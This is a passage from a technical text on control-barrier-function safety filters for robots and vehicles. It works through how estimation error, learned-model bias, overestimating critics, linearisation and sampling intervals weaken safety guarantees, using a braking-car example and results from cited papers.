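$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h + e) = -\alpha h - \alpha e$$

This is the inequality for a slightly wrong model, with $\varepsilon = \alpha e$. The limit on the depth of the excursion, $\varepsilon/\alpha$, is therefore $e$. Changing $\alpha$ does not reduce this limit, although a smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter brake earlier. With $\alpha = 2$ and an error of 0.5 m, a numerical solution gives an impact speed of about 1.8 m/s.

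### Enlarging the unsafe set

If the designer knows that the distance error never exceeds 0.5 m, the half-metre margin described earlier corrects for it by treating everything within 0.5 m of the obstacle as part of the obstacle. The car then stops in time, but it stops a metre early when the estimate is 0.5 m too short.

Yaghoubi, Fainekos and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions*, turn this into a general rule. Let $\epsilon$ be the bound on the estimation error, and let $h_\epsilon$ be the highest value of $h$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of any unsafe state. If $h$ at the estimated state exceeds $h_\epsilon$, the true state is safe. If the true state were unsafe, the estimate would lie within $\epsilon$ of it, so $h$ at the estimate could not exceed $h_\epsilon$.

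Their error bound comes from an extended Kalman filter, which is an estimator, not a safety filter. It predicts the state with a model and corrects the prediction after each measurement. The bound holds with probability $1 - p_e$, so the designer has to divide the permitted risk between the estimator and the controller. If the total may be 5% and $p_e$ is 1%, about 4% remains for the controller. Higher confidence requires a wider margin, because $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\sqrt{p_e}$. A tenfold reduction in $p_e$ makes the margin 3.2 times as wide. The bound also requires the noise and the initial error to be small enough, and an engineer can't observe the initial error directly.

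A filter that plans ahead has a further problem, because it simulates the backup controller from an estimated starting point. The real machine starts somewhere else, and its backup controller will also act on estimates. van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, surround the simulated path with a tube that has to satisfy the constraints all the way and end inside the backup controller's own safe set. If the current error is at most $\delta$, their general formula for the radius of the tube after a time $\tau$ is

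$$\delta\, e^{L\tau}$$

where $L$ measures how strongly the dynamics vary with the state. An error of 0.1 m grows to 0.45 m in 1.5 seconds if $L$ is 1 per second, but to 9 m if $L$ is 3. The formula holds for a very broad class of systems, and van Wijk and colleagues warn that it may be impractical for some of them. In return, they can prove that a safe command within the machine's limits always exists. They assume measurement noise with a known bound and an exact model, and they leave out model error deliberately in order to isolate the effect of estimation.

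The filter also needs a bound on the current error. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) updates this bound at every step. In the simplest version, the new bound is $\rho$ times the old one plus an allowance $w$ for new disturbances, with $\rho < 1$. The bound settles at $w/(1-\rho)$, so with $\rho = 0.9$ and $w = 2$ cm the filter has to allow for an error of 20 cm in the long run. A second version also uses the latest measurement, and its bound is larger when that measurement is further from the prediction.

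Worst-case bounds like these cover bias as well as noise, because the proofs use only the size of the error, but the designer has to include the bias when choosing the bound.

### An experiment with noisy position estimates

Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, measured how much it helps to allow for estimation error. They apply reachability analysis to the estimate together with its covariance, a matrix that describes how large the error is likely to be in each direction. They enlarge the unsafe set by $\kappa$ standard deviations of the position error in the worst direction. They also assume that each estimator correction shifts the estimate in the most harmful way possible, within a limit that also depends on $\kappa$.

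In the first of three simulations, a vehicle tries to evade a pursuer that always makes the most dangerous turn. In the second, a drone flies past an obstacle in the worst possible wind. In the third, a car drives through an obstacle region while measuring its position from a beacon whose readings become less accurate with distance. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, with $\kappa = 3$ for the filters that use it. The pursuit column is for the largest of three initial uncertainties.

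| Filter | Pursuit (7,500 runs) | Drone (2,000 runs) | Car (2,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Treats the estimate as exact | 24.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| Fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimation-aware | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The car simulation isolates estimation error best because it has no opponent and no wind. A filter that treated the estimate as exact prevented about a third of the collisions. It first intervened when the car was 1 m from the centre of an obstacle of radius 0.5 m, while the estimation-aware filter intervened at 2.1 m. The estimation-aware filter and the filter with the largest fixed margin both prevented all collisions, but the fixed-margin filter was active in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the estimation-aware one.

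Fixed margins did worst in the pursuit. Paudel and Borquez attribute this to the estimator's corrections, which kept pushing the estimate into the enlarged unsafe set and gradually used up the margin, even while the filter was giving the best possible commands.

Allowing for the error doesn't always mean more intervention. On the drone, the estimation-aware filter changed the commands less in total than the filter that ignored the error, because it intervened earlier. In the pursuit it was far more cautious, intervening in 91% of the runs in that column, although only 25% would have ended in a collision without a filter. Paudel and Borquez made the noise large on purpose. In the pursuit, the standard deviation of the position error settles at 0.22, and a collision means coming within 0.25. With better sensors, all the differences in the table would probably be smaller.

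By the theorem, when the filter certifies a state, the true position is safe with a probability of at least 98.9% for $\kappa = 3$. With the smallest initial uncertainty, 2.5% of the pursuit runs ended in a collision. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound applies to each instant separately and a five-second run contains many instants.

The theorem also assumes that the estimator is consistent, meaning that its errors average to zero and are as large as its covariance indicates. A biased sensor violates this assumption without increasing the covariance, because a Kalman filter computes the covariance from noise levels the designer assumed. Suppose the braking car's estimator reports a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the safety filter adds a margin of three standard deviations, or 0.3 m. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 m, the margin is 0.2 m too small and the car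 typically hits the obstacle at 1.4 m/s. It stops in time only if noise offsets the missing 0.2 m, which has a probability of about 2%.

### Models learned from another controller's data

A learned model of the dynamics can fit its training data almost perfectly and still be badly biased in the states where the filter relies on it. The data come from the states an earlier controller visited and the commands it gave there, but the filtered system visits other states and the filter gives other commands.

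Suppose engineers fit a braking model to recordings of gentle driving, with decelerations of up to 2 m/s². The brakes deliver any commanded deceleration up to 4 m/s² but no more. A straight line fits all the recordings, and testing it on more recordings of gentle driving would show no error. But the line also predicts that a command of 5 m/s² will produce 5 m/s². The switching filter relies on that prediction, which results in the wet-road crash at 2.7 m/s.

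A low average error is weak evidence that a model is accurate near the boundary, because few of the data may come from there. Suppose the average error over the data is 0.02 m/s² and 1% of the data come from states near the boundary. If the model is perfect everywhere else, its average error near the boundary is 2 m/s². A filtered system whose nominal controller keeps driving it towards the boundary may spend half its time there, and its average error would then be 1 m/s², which is 50 times the average over the data.

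The filter can also corrupt new data when it replaces the learned controller's command and the log records only what the controller proposed. If the controller proposes coasting towards an obstacle and the filter brakes instead, the log will show the car slowing down while coasting. A model trained on this log would predict that coasting is safe. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for critics, the networks that estimate how good a command is in the long run. A critic trained on the executed commands estimates values for the filtered system, but one trained only on the proposed commands generally does not. Logging the executed commands solves this problem, but it does not supply data from states the system has never visited.

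As the filter improves, failures become rare in the data, so the network has fewer examples of what it needs to recognise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) addresses this by storing safe and unsafe experience separately and fixing the proportion of each in the training data.

A filter can also respond to model error while it runs. *When World Models Lie* (2026) does this for world models, networks that compress observations such as camera images into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change. The method records recent prediction errors and searches all the states consistent with errors of that size for the lowest safety value. The filter uses this value, so it becomes more cautious when predictions have been poor and stays close to the ordinary filter when they have been good. But the record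 contains only past errors, and the first prediction in an unfamiliar region may be much worse than any of them.

### Picking the command that looks safest

Many learned filters have no model and instead use a network trained to estimate a safety value for each state and command. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) defines this value as the smallest clearance that will occur if the machine carries out the command briefly and the safest possible commands afterwards. A command is safe if its value is at least zero.

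Even if the network's estimates are unbiased, choosing the command with the highest estimate introduces a bias. Suppose two commands are equally safe, and each estimate has an independent error of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate has an error of −1 only when both errors are −1, which happens one time in four, so its average error is +0.5.

The effect grows with the number of commands. With ten equally safe commands and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 on average, and with a hundred commands by 2.5. The errors of a real network are usually similar for similar commands, which weakens the effect, and if all the errors were identical, the effect would vanish.

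A filter that looks for the acceptable command closest to the nominal one has the same problem in another form. Suppose all ten commands are unsafe, with true values of −1. With the same errors, each has a 16% chance of an estimate above zero. The chance that at least one of the ten appears safe is

$$1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 0.82$$

The filter would then usually find a "safe" command where none exists.

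Training can make the bias worse. In a typical method, the target for a state's value uses the highest estimate at the next state, so an overestimate there raises the estimates for earlier states. Designers usually limit this build-up with a discount factor $\gamma$ below one, which reduces the weight of later events. If each update adds an error of at most $b$, the final error is at most $b/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100b$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

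Discounting introduces an optimistic bias of its own. In Kim and Kim's continuous-time version, the discounted value is a weighted average of clearances along the path, and an average can't be lower than the smallest clearance. Imagine a machine that has a clearance of 1 for one second and then −1 forever, whatever anyone does. The correct value is −1. At a discount rate of $\lambda = 1$ per second, the discounted value is

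$$1 - 2e^{-1} = 0.26$$

and the doomed state counts as safe. Kim and Kim reduce $\lambda$ by a factor of a thousand during training. If they start from 10 per second, as they do when the machine takes a measurement every 0.01 seconds, the final value in this example is −0.98. *FAITH* (2026), which also trains its safety network with a discount factor, accordingly describes the result as a "learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate".

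### Pessimistic estimates and their cost

The usual remedy is to make the estimates deliberately pessimistic. Kim and Kim train two value networks and use the lower estimate in the training target. With independent unit errors, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56 on average, which offsets part of the selection effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trains several networks to predict the probability of staying safe and gives most weight to the lowest predictions. Its filter can also intervene more strongly when the networks disagree. For controllers that learn only from recorded data, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of unsafe commands and of commands unlike those in the recordings.

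*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier form of the idea, the conservative safety critic, which is a network that estimates the probability of failure. During training, an extra term raises this estimate for commands that the current controller would choose and lowers it for commands that appear in the data. A command that the controller favours but has never tried therefore receives a high failure estimate. Before each step, the method draws up to 100 commands from the controller and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. As in the example with a hundred commands, this selection favours commands whose risk is underestimated, so the deliberate overestimate has to be large enough to offset that bias.

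Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the controller may change in one update, because the critic's data come from the old controller. They prove that, with high probability, the new controller's probability of failure is at most

$$\chi + \zeta - H\Delta + \gamma H^2 \epsilon_C \sqrt{2\delta}$$

Here $H$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$, $\chi$ is the failure rate that the designer permits, $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\Delta$ is the average deliberate overestimate, $\delta$ is the permitted change in the controller, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest effect of the new controller's commands on the failure probability in any state. The last term accounts for the shift in the data, and it can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it equals about $1400\,\epsilon_C$. Unless $\Delta$ cancels most of that, $\epsilon_C$ has to be below 0.0007 for the formula to give a probability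 less than one. The formula shows which quantities matter, but the evidence that the method works comes from trials.

The conservative critic was tested on five simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze with traps, steering a car through such a maze, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and walking with a four-legged robot without falling. The comparison methods included ordinary reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning with a penalty for failure, an established constrained method and a critic made of several networks. Every method with a safety threshold was allowed a failure rate of 3%, and each experiment used four random seeds. The conservative critic had up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier safe-exploration methods, and its task performance was comparable or better.

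Failures still occurred even when the permitted rate was set to zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's large errors early in training. The failure rate fell below the threshold after about 500 episodes. Some failures were unavoidable because the method learns what is dangerous only from failures. Stricter thresholds reduced failures but slowed learning of the task.

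*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found the same remaining error when it compared two filters on two simulated tasks. The filter that relied on a learned safety value still allowed violations, though fewer than either of two unfiltered baselines. The paper attributes these violations to the network's approximation error. The other filter, which checks commands by simulating ahead, allowed no violations across five random seeds. On one of the tasks, the controller trained with this filter also earned a clearly higher reward than the one trained with the learned-value filter.

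In the example with unit errors, the filter could cancel the average overestimate from ten commands by subtracting 1.54 from every estimate. It would then wrongly reject a command with a true value of +1, which is comfortably safe, 71% of the time, up from 16% without the subtraction. A designer can use recorded errors to choose a smaller correction, for instance with conformal prediction, but any correction that blocks more unsafe commands will also block more safe ones.

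Overestimates of danger are also harder to notice than underestimates. If the network underestimates the danger of a command, the machine carries it out and the resulting failure appears in the data. But the filter blocks a command whose danger is overestimated, so no new data show that the command was safe.

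## Errors from linearising the model and sampling in time

A filter can introduce errors even when its model is accurate and its measurements are unbiased. To find a command quickly, it usually replaces a curved constraint with a straight one, and it checks the constraint only at intervals. Either simplification can make it brake too late.

### Why filters linearise

If a constraint is linear in the command, the permitted commands lie on one side of a line or plane, and exactly one of them is closest to the nominal command. The filter can find this closest command with a quadratic program or, if there is only one constraint, with a short formula.

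A curved constraint is harder to handle because a search may stop at a local minimum, a command that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, first used a network to predict a safety quantity from the state and command together. They corrected commands by gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps downhill. The corrected commands were safe, but the search was slow, could end in a local minimum, and needed a separate penalty weight for each constraint, so they replaced the network with a linear model.

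Linearity introduces no error in some cases, such as the braking car, where $dh/dt$ is already linear in the acceleration. Errors arise when the filter predicts over a finite step, or when the designer replaces the true dynamics or barrier function with a linear approximation.

### The error of a tangent

The usual linear approximation of a function $f$ is its tangent at some point $x_0$. By Taylor's theorem,

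$$f(x) = f(x_0) + f'(x_0)(x - x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(\xi)(x - x_0)^2$$

where $\xi$ lies somewhere between $x_0$ and $x$. The linear model leaves out the last term, called the remainder. It grows with the square of the distance from $x_0$, and its sign depends on which way the function curves.

The car's stopping distance is $v^2/10$. At 4 m/s this is 1.6 m, with a slope of 0.8 m for each additional m/s, so the tangent predicts 1.6 + 0.8 · 2 = 3.2 m at 6 m/s. The true distance is 3.6 m. A switching filter that relies on the tangent brakes 0.4 m too late, and the car hits the obstacle at

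$$\sqrt{6^2 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 3.2} = 2 \text{ m/s}$$

If this car is travelling faster than the speed at which the designer linearised the model, its impact speed equals the difference between the two speeds.

The stopping distance is a convex function of speed, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so the tangent at 4 m/s underestimates it at every other speed. At 2 m/s the tangent gives a stopping distance of zero, but the car needs 0.4 m.

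Fitting a line to data instead of taking a tangent doesn't solve the problem. The least-squares line through the stopping distances for speeds spread evenly between 0 and 6 m/s is $0.6v - 0.6$. Its average error is zero, but at 6 m/s it predicts 3.0 m, a worse prediction than the tangent gives. The line overestimates the distance at medium speeds and underestimates it at the top speed, where an error does the most damage.

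Curvature can also make a linear model underestimate clearance. Suppose a robot touches a round pillar with a radius of 10 m and moves 1 m sideways along the tangent. The linear model predicts no change in clearance, but the robot is now 5 cm from the pillar. If the robot were touching the inside wall of a round arena of the same radius, the same movement would take it 5 cm through the wall. The error is unsafe only in the arena, because a linear model overestimates a concave function, such as clearance inside the arena, and underestimates a convex one, such as distance to the pillar.

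If the designer knows that the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, a margin of $\frac{1}{2}M(x-x_0)^2$ covers the error. For the car, $M = 0.2$, so the margin is exactly the missing 0.4 m. For a learned model, the designer often has no reliable value of $M$.

Taking a new tangent at every check reduces the error considerably, because each tangent only has to be accurate for one step. After a step of length $T$ at acceleration $a$, the car's clearance includes the term $-a^2T^2/10$, which a tangent taken at $a = 0$ omits. Under full braking, the tangent therefore overestimates the clearance by 2.5 cm for a step of 0.1 seconds and by 62.5 cm for a step of 0.5 seconds.

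### The 2018 safety layer

Dalal and colleagues wanted to run learning controllers on equipment such as data-centre cooling systems, where operators often have logs of past operation but can't describe the controller that produced them. Their filter, which they call a safety layer, keeps a measured quantity $c$, such as a temperature, below a limit $C$. It predicts the quantity one step ahead with

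$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s) \cdot a$$

where $s$ is the present state, $s'$ the next one and $a$ the command. A small neural network computes $g(s)$, the sensitivity of $c$ to each entry of the command. The prediction is linear in the command, but $g$ can depend on the state in a complicated way.

The closest safe command then follows from two lines of arithmetic:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s) \cdot a_{\text{nominal}} - C}{g(s) \cdot g(s)}\right), \qquad a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{nominal}} - \lambda\, g(s)$$

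The numerator is the amount by which the nominal command would exceed the limit. If it is positive, the formula moves the command in the direction that lowers $c$ fastest, just far enough to reach the limit. For example, suppose a ball is at 0.85, its limit is 0.9, and the command is a velocity that acts for 0.1 seconds, so $g = 0.1$. A nominal velocity of 1 would take the ball to 0.95. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.05/0.01 = 5$ and a corrected velocity of 0.5, which takes the ball to 0.9.

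Dalal and colleagues trained the sensitivity network before the controller began to learn, using 1,000 episodes of random commands for each task. Ten hidden neurons were enough. They then tested the filter on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target inside an interval or a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target inside a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena.

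The experiments recorded no violations with the filter on any task in 10 runs with different random seeds. Without it, many episodes ended at a boundary. A penalty for approaching the boundary did not solve this at any of the six penalty-zone widths tested. The filter also helped the controllers learn. On the spaceship tasks, only the filtered controller learned to reach the target, because every crash sent an unfiltered ship back to the start.

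The zero applies only after pretraining. During pretraining, random commands could still take the ball or spaceship across a boundary, which ended the episode.

The tasks suited a linear model because nothing in them made the motion change abruptly, and a smooth function is nearly straight over a short step. The formula also assumes that at most one constraint needs correction at a time. It calculates $\lambda$ for every constraint but applies only the largest correction, so a ball flying diagonally into a corner may be slowed towards one wall but not the other. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble with corners. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) extends the filter to several agents and drops the single-constraint assumption.

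The tasks also included a margin. The filter began correcting when the ball was 0.1 from the edge of its region and when the spaceship was 0.05 from the edge of its corridor, each 1 unit wide. The margin mattered more for the spaceship, because the model predicts no change in $c$ when the command is zero. This is correct for the ball, whose command is its velocity, but a spaceship with its engines off keeps drifting, and the margin gave the filter a few steps to slow it. Applied to the braking car, the same model would predict that coasting at 6 m/s leaves the distance to the obstacle unchanged.

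When Dalal and colleagues held one random command throughout each training episode instead of drawing a new one at every step, the network predicted more accurately but the filter worked less well. They concluded that varied data mattered more than a low validation error.

### Later tests

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran the safety layer on six other simulated tasks with five random seeds each. The table gives the percentage of time steps with a violation after training.

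| Task | No filter | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 |
| Cart-pole with a limit on angular velocity | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| Quadrotor confined to a permitted area | 48.4 | 18.8 |
| Point robot among hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube past another cube | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Car in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The filter reduced violations on every task, though barely for the point robot, but it did not eliminate them on any task. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to errors in the linear approximation and to the fact that the filter checks only one step ahead, so it misses later dangers.

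Their test also removed one of the conditions that had helped in 2018. They gave every filter a signal equal to 1 after an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so that no method could benefit from task-specific design. This signal stays at 0 until a violation happens, so its slope gives little warning, whereas a distance shrinks gradually as a robot approaches an obstacle. Linearisation therefore can't explain all of the remaining violations.

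A nonlinear filter does not necessarily do better. Zhang and colleagues built one that corrects a command in up to 20 gradient steps, using a network's estimate of future violations. When it filtered the commands of an unconstrained controller, the four-legged robot exceeded the speed limit in 38.9% of steps, three times as often as with the safety layer. They suggest that these commands were too far from safe ones for the gradient steps to correct. The robot exceeded the limit in 0.6% of steps when the filter was combined with a controller trained to respect it.

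In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared these two filters on a range of simulated robots. The linear model worked very well for a drone and a three-joint arm, but it was less accurate for a four-legged robot with eight joint torques, and violations increased considerably. The other filter also looks further ahead, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linearisation. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) pretrained the safety layer on a million random steps of a pushing task. The layer did no better than the paper's own method in reward or safety, which the paper attributes to how hard it is to learn an accurate cost function.

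Linear filters suit a quadrotor better, because the rotor forces enter its equations of motion linearly. *CALOS* (2026) uses one to keep a quadrotor's roll and pitch within 60 degrees. The version with a quadratic program had no roll violations in nominal conditions. In a harder test, the quadrotor started far from its intended path, which had never happened in training. With another version of the filter, it exceeded the limits at the start of this test, but never for more than three steps in a row.

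### Koopman models

A Koopman model aims to keep the linear constraint but avoid the error of a tangent. It adds coordinates to the state, chosen so that the longer list evolves linearly. Take a system with two state variables:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.9x, \qquad y_{\text{next}} = 0.5y + x^2$$

The term $x^2$ makes the system nonlinear. If we add a third coordinate $w = x^2$, then $w_{\text{next}} = 0.81w$ and $y_{\text{next}} = 0.5y + w$, and all three equations are linear. This model is exact everywhere, unlike a tangent approximation.

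Commands make this harder. If we describe the braking car by $d$, $v$ and $v^2$, the barrier function $h = d - v^2/10$ is exactly linear in these coordinates. But after one step of length $T$, the third coordinate becomes

$$(v + aT)^2 = v^2 + 2vaT + a^2T^2$$

so the effect of braking on $v^2$ depends on the speed, whereas a linear model gives each command a fixed effect. Suppose the designer sets that effect to its value at 4 m/s. The model then predicts that 0.1 seconds of full braking shortens the stopping distance by 0.4 m. At 2 m/s the true figure is less than 0.2 m, so the model overstates the clearance.

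For most machines, no short list of coordinates gives an exact linear model, and a filter has to allow for the difference. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Kushwaha and Biron measure this difference and add it to the constraint as a margin. They record 10,000 transitions under random commands, add 32 nonlinear features to the state and fit a linear model. On a further 2,000 transitions, they calculate how much the model's prediction error changes $h$. The margin $\rho$ is the 95th percentile of these changes. The filter then requires

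$$h_{\text{predicted}} \ge 0.1\,h + \rho$$

If the error in $h$ is at most $\rho$, the true next value is at least $0.1h$, and the system stays in the safe set.

This filter was compared with an unfiltered learning controller and with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty during training to keep total violations below a limit. The table gives the margin and the percentage of time steps with a violation, averaged over three seeds.

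| Task | $\rho$ | Unfiltered | Koopman filter | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23.0 | 0 | 20.4 |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 0.0009 | 35.0 | 0 | 33.2 |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 12.55 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Walker | 0.698 | 77.8 | 37.0 | 3.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 97.9 | 82.8 | 97.7 |

On quadrotor tracking, the filter removed 97% of the violations. A fixed penalty for violations gave a violation rate of 0.7%, almost as low as the filter's, and scored higher on the task.

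The quadrotor also needed a different barrier function. It had to stay above a minimum altitude, but thrust changes the vertical speed first and the altitude only later. In the one-step model, the command had almost no effect on altitude, so the filter could hardly correct anything, however accurate the model. Kushwaha and Biron solved this by combining altitude and vertical speed in one barrier function, which made the command's effect 40 times as large.

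Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots with a speed limit. The filter failed to enforce the limit on either robot, and it also reduced the task reward on HalfCheetah by 70%. The speed changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground, and the linear model could not reproduce this. Adding more features of the same kind did not reduce the error much.

### Why violations remained

Kushwaha and Biron attribute the quadrotor's lapses in tracking to aggressive manoeuvres in which no command within the motors' limits satisfied the constraint. The filter then relaxes the constraint by an amount called slack, and the proof no longer applies. They do not break down the 0.40% by cause, so model error may also have contributed. The bound $\rho$ is defined so that 5% of the errors in the held-out data exceed it, and the trained controller visits different states from those reached by the random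 commands that produced the data.

Raising the percentile would help only up to a point. For 98% confidence that $\rho$ covers every error in an episode of 1,000 steps with two constraints, the failure probability for each constraint at each step would have to be one in 100,000. Kushwaha and Biron point out that 2,000 measurements are too few to give any finite margin at that level.

They give two explanations for the running robots. When the robot is below the speed limit, a large $\rho$ requires more clearance than any command can provide, so the condition can be met only with slack. When the robot is far above the limit, $0.1h + \rho$ becomes negative, and they argue that every command then satisfies the condition, so the filter would have no effect.

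The second explanation appears to be wrong. Walker's lowest value of $h$ was about −7.8, so the condition requires a predicted value of at least −0.78 + 0.70 = −0.08. Although this is negative, the robot would have to lose nearly all its excess speed in a single step to reach it. The first explanation, that no available command is strong enough, covers both cases and agrees with the frequent use of slack recorded on both robots.

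They recommend calculating $\rho$ before training to test whether the filter will work. The violation rates in the table support this, although they come from only four simulated machines. Since $\rho$ has the same units as $h$, its size is meaningful only relative to the machine's normal clearance.

### Checking only at intervals

Gaps between checks cause a further error, even if every calculation is exact. Suppose the switching filter checks every 0.1 seconds. If the car passes the 3.6 m mark just after a check, it travels another 0.6 m before the filter responds, begins to brake at 3.0 m and hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{10 \cdot 0.6} = 2.4$ m/s. Checking ten times as often reduces the worst impact speed only to 0.8 m/s, because that speed is proportional to the square root of the time between checks. If the filter also uses the tangent from 4 m/s, the two errors add up to 1 m, and the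 impact speed with checks every 0.1 seconds is 3.2 m/s.

The barrier-function filter with $\alpha = 2$ works much better at the same interval. While the car brakes at a constant rate, its clearance shrinks at a decreasing rate, so the rate of loss accepted at one check is an upper limit until the next. At least $1 - \alpha T = 80\%$ of the clearance therefore remains at the next check. This argument fails if $\alpha$ exceeds 10 per second, or if the nominal controller accelerates the car between checks.

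*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) gives corrections that work for any sampled-data system. One standard correction relies on the state moving only a limited distance between checks. If the state moves at speed at most $\Delta$, and the terms of the barrier condition change by at most $l$ per unit of distance, then a margin of $lT\Delta$ covers any change in those terms during the time $T$ between checks.

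Their newer correction needs at most half that margin. Let $M$ be the fastest rate at which $dh/dt$ can fall while the command stays constant, or zero if it can't fall. At each check the filter requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,h + \frac{1}{2}TM, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

By Taylor's theorem, now applied to time, the clearance at a time $\tau$ after the check is at least

$$h + \tau\frac{dh}{dt} - \frac{1}{2}M\tau^2 \;\ge\; \left(1 - \frac{\gamma\tau}{T}\right)h + \frac{1}{2}M\tau(T - \tau)$$

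Neither term on the right is negative between checks, so the system stays in the safe set throughout, provided some permitted command meets the stricter condition at every check.

If the car can accelerate as well as brake at 5 m/s², then $M = 10$ m/s². With checks every 0.1 seconds, the margin on $dh/dt$ is 0.5 m/s. For $\gamma = 1$, this is equivalent to shrinking the safe set by $T^2M/2 = 5$ cm. Checking every 0.01 seconds reduces the shrinkage to half a millimetre.

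Breeden and colleagues calculated how much of the safe set is lost under each correction for a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle of radius 10. They included an older formula in which the margin grows exponentially with the sampling interval. The table shows the smallest loss that each formula allows.

| Interval $T$ | Exponential formula | $lT\Delta$ | $\frac{1}{2}TM$ |
|---|---|---|---|
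| 0.1 | about $10^{42}$ | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

At the longest interval, the exponential formula leaves no usable space. As the interval shortens, the loss from $lT\Delta$ falls linearly and the loss from $\frac{1}{2}TM$ falls quadratically. When a second obstacle left a gap 0.3 wide, only the filters with the $\frac{1}{2}TM$ correction let the vehicle through.

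A designer can also accept a small excursion. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the system stays in a slightly enlarged set if the error from holding the command between samples is small enough. The $\varepsilon/\alpha$ limit describes a similar enlargement for model error.

Checking only the predicted states at the sampling times is a different mistake. At 6 m/s and 0.1-second intervals, these states are 0.6 m apart, and a post 0.3 m wide could fit between two of them. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares $h$ at successive checks but adds a margin to cover the motion in between. Filters that simulate a backup controller also have to account for the sampling intervals, so *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) simulates one that holds each command until the next update,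 as the real controller will.

Shorter intervals require faster computation, which is one reason for linearising. On a desktop computer, Zhang and colleagues could run the safety layer 1,250 times a second and their 20-step gradient filter 400 times. A car at 6 m/s travels about 5 mm between checks with the safety layer and 15 mm with the gradient filter. This 1 cm difference is small compared with the tangent's 40 cm error, so this car doesn't need the time that a linear model saves on such a fast computer. The saving could matter more on a slower onboard computer.

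## When the error exceeds its assumed bound

Every margin described so far depends on a number that an engineer must supply, such as the weakest braking the car will ever have or the largest error in a position estimate. The proofs assume this number is correct. If the braking is weaker or the error is larger than assumed, the guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose the braking car's engineers know that wet roads weaken the brakes, and decide that the car can always brake at 4.5 m/s² or more. The switching filter then takes over at 36/9 = 4 m. If the road allows only 4 m/s², the speed at the obstacle follows from

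$$v^2 = 6^2 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 4 = 4$$

so the car hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. Allowing for some error helped, because the filter that assumed 5 m/s² hit at 2.7 m/s on the same road. The car still crashed because the bound itself was too optimistic.

Engineers can take a bound from physics, from the largest error in their records, from a Gaussian process or from conformal prediction.

### Physical limits and recorded errors

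Friction limits a car's deceleration to $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². A bound of 4.5 m/s² corresponds to a coefficient of 0.46, and the true value of 4 m/s² to 0.41. The formula is very reliable, but the coefficient is uncertain. The filter's bound must be based on the lowest coefficient the car will ever meet, and the engineers' estimate of that depends on which roads they considered. On ice the coefficient may be 0.1, in which case the car can brake at only about 1 m/s² and needs 18 m to stop from 6 m/s.

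Engineers can instead record $n$ emergency stops and use the weakest as the bound. This assumes that future stops will happen under the same mix of conditions. If so, the weakest of the $n$ recorded stops and the next $m$ stops is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that a future stop falls below the bound is

$$\frac{m}{n + m}$$

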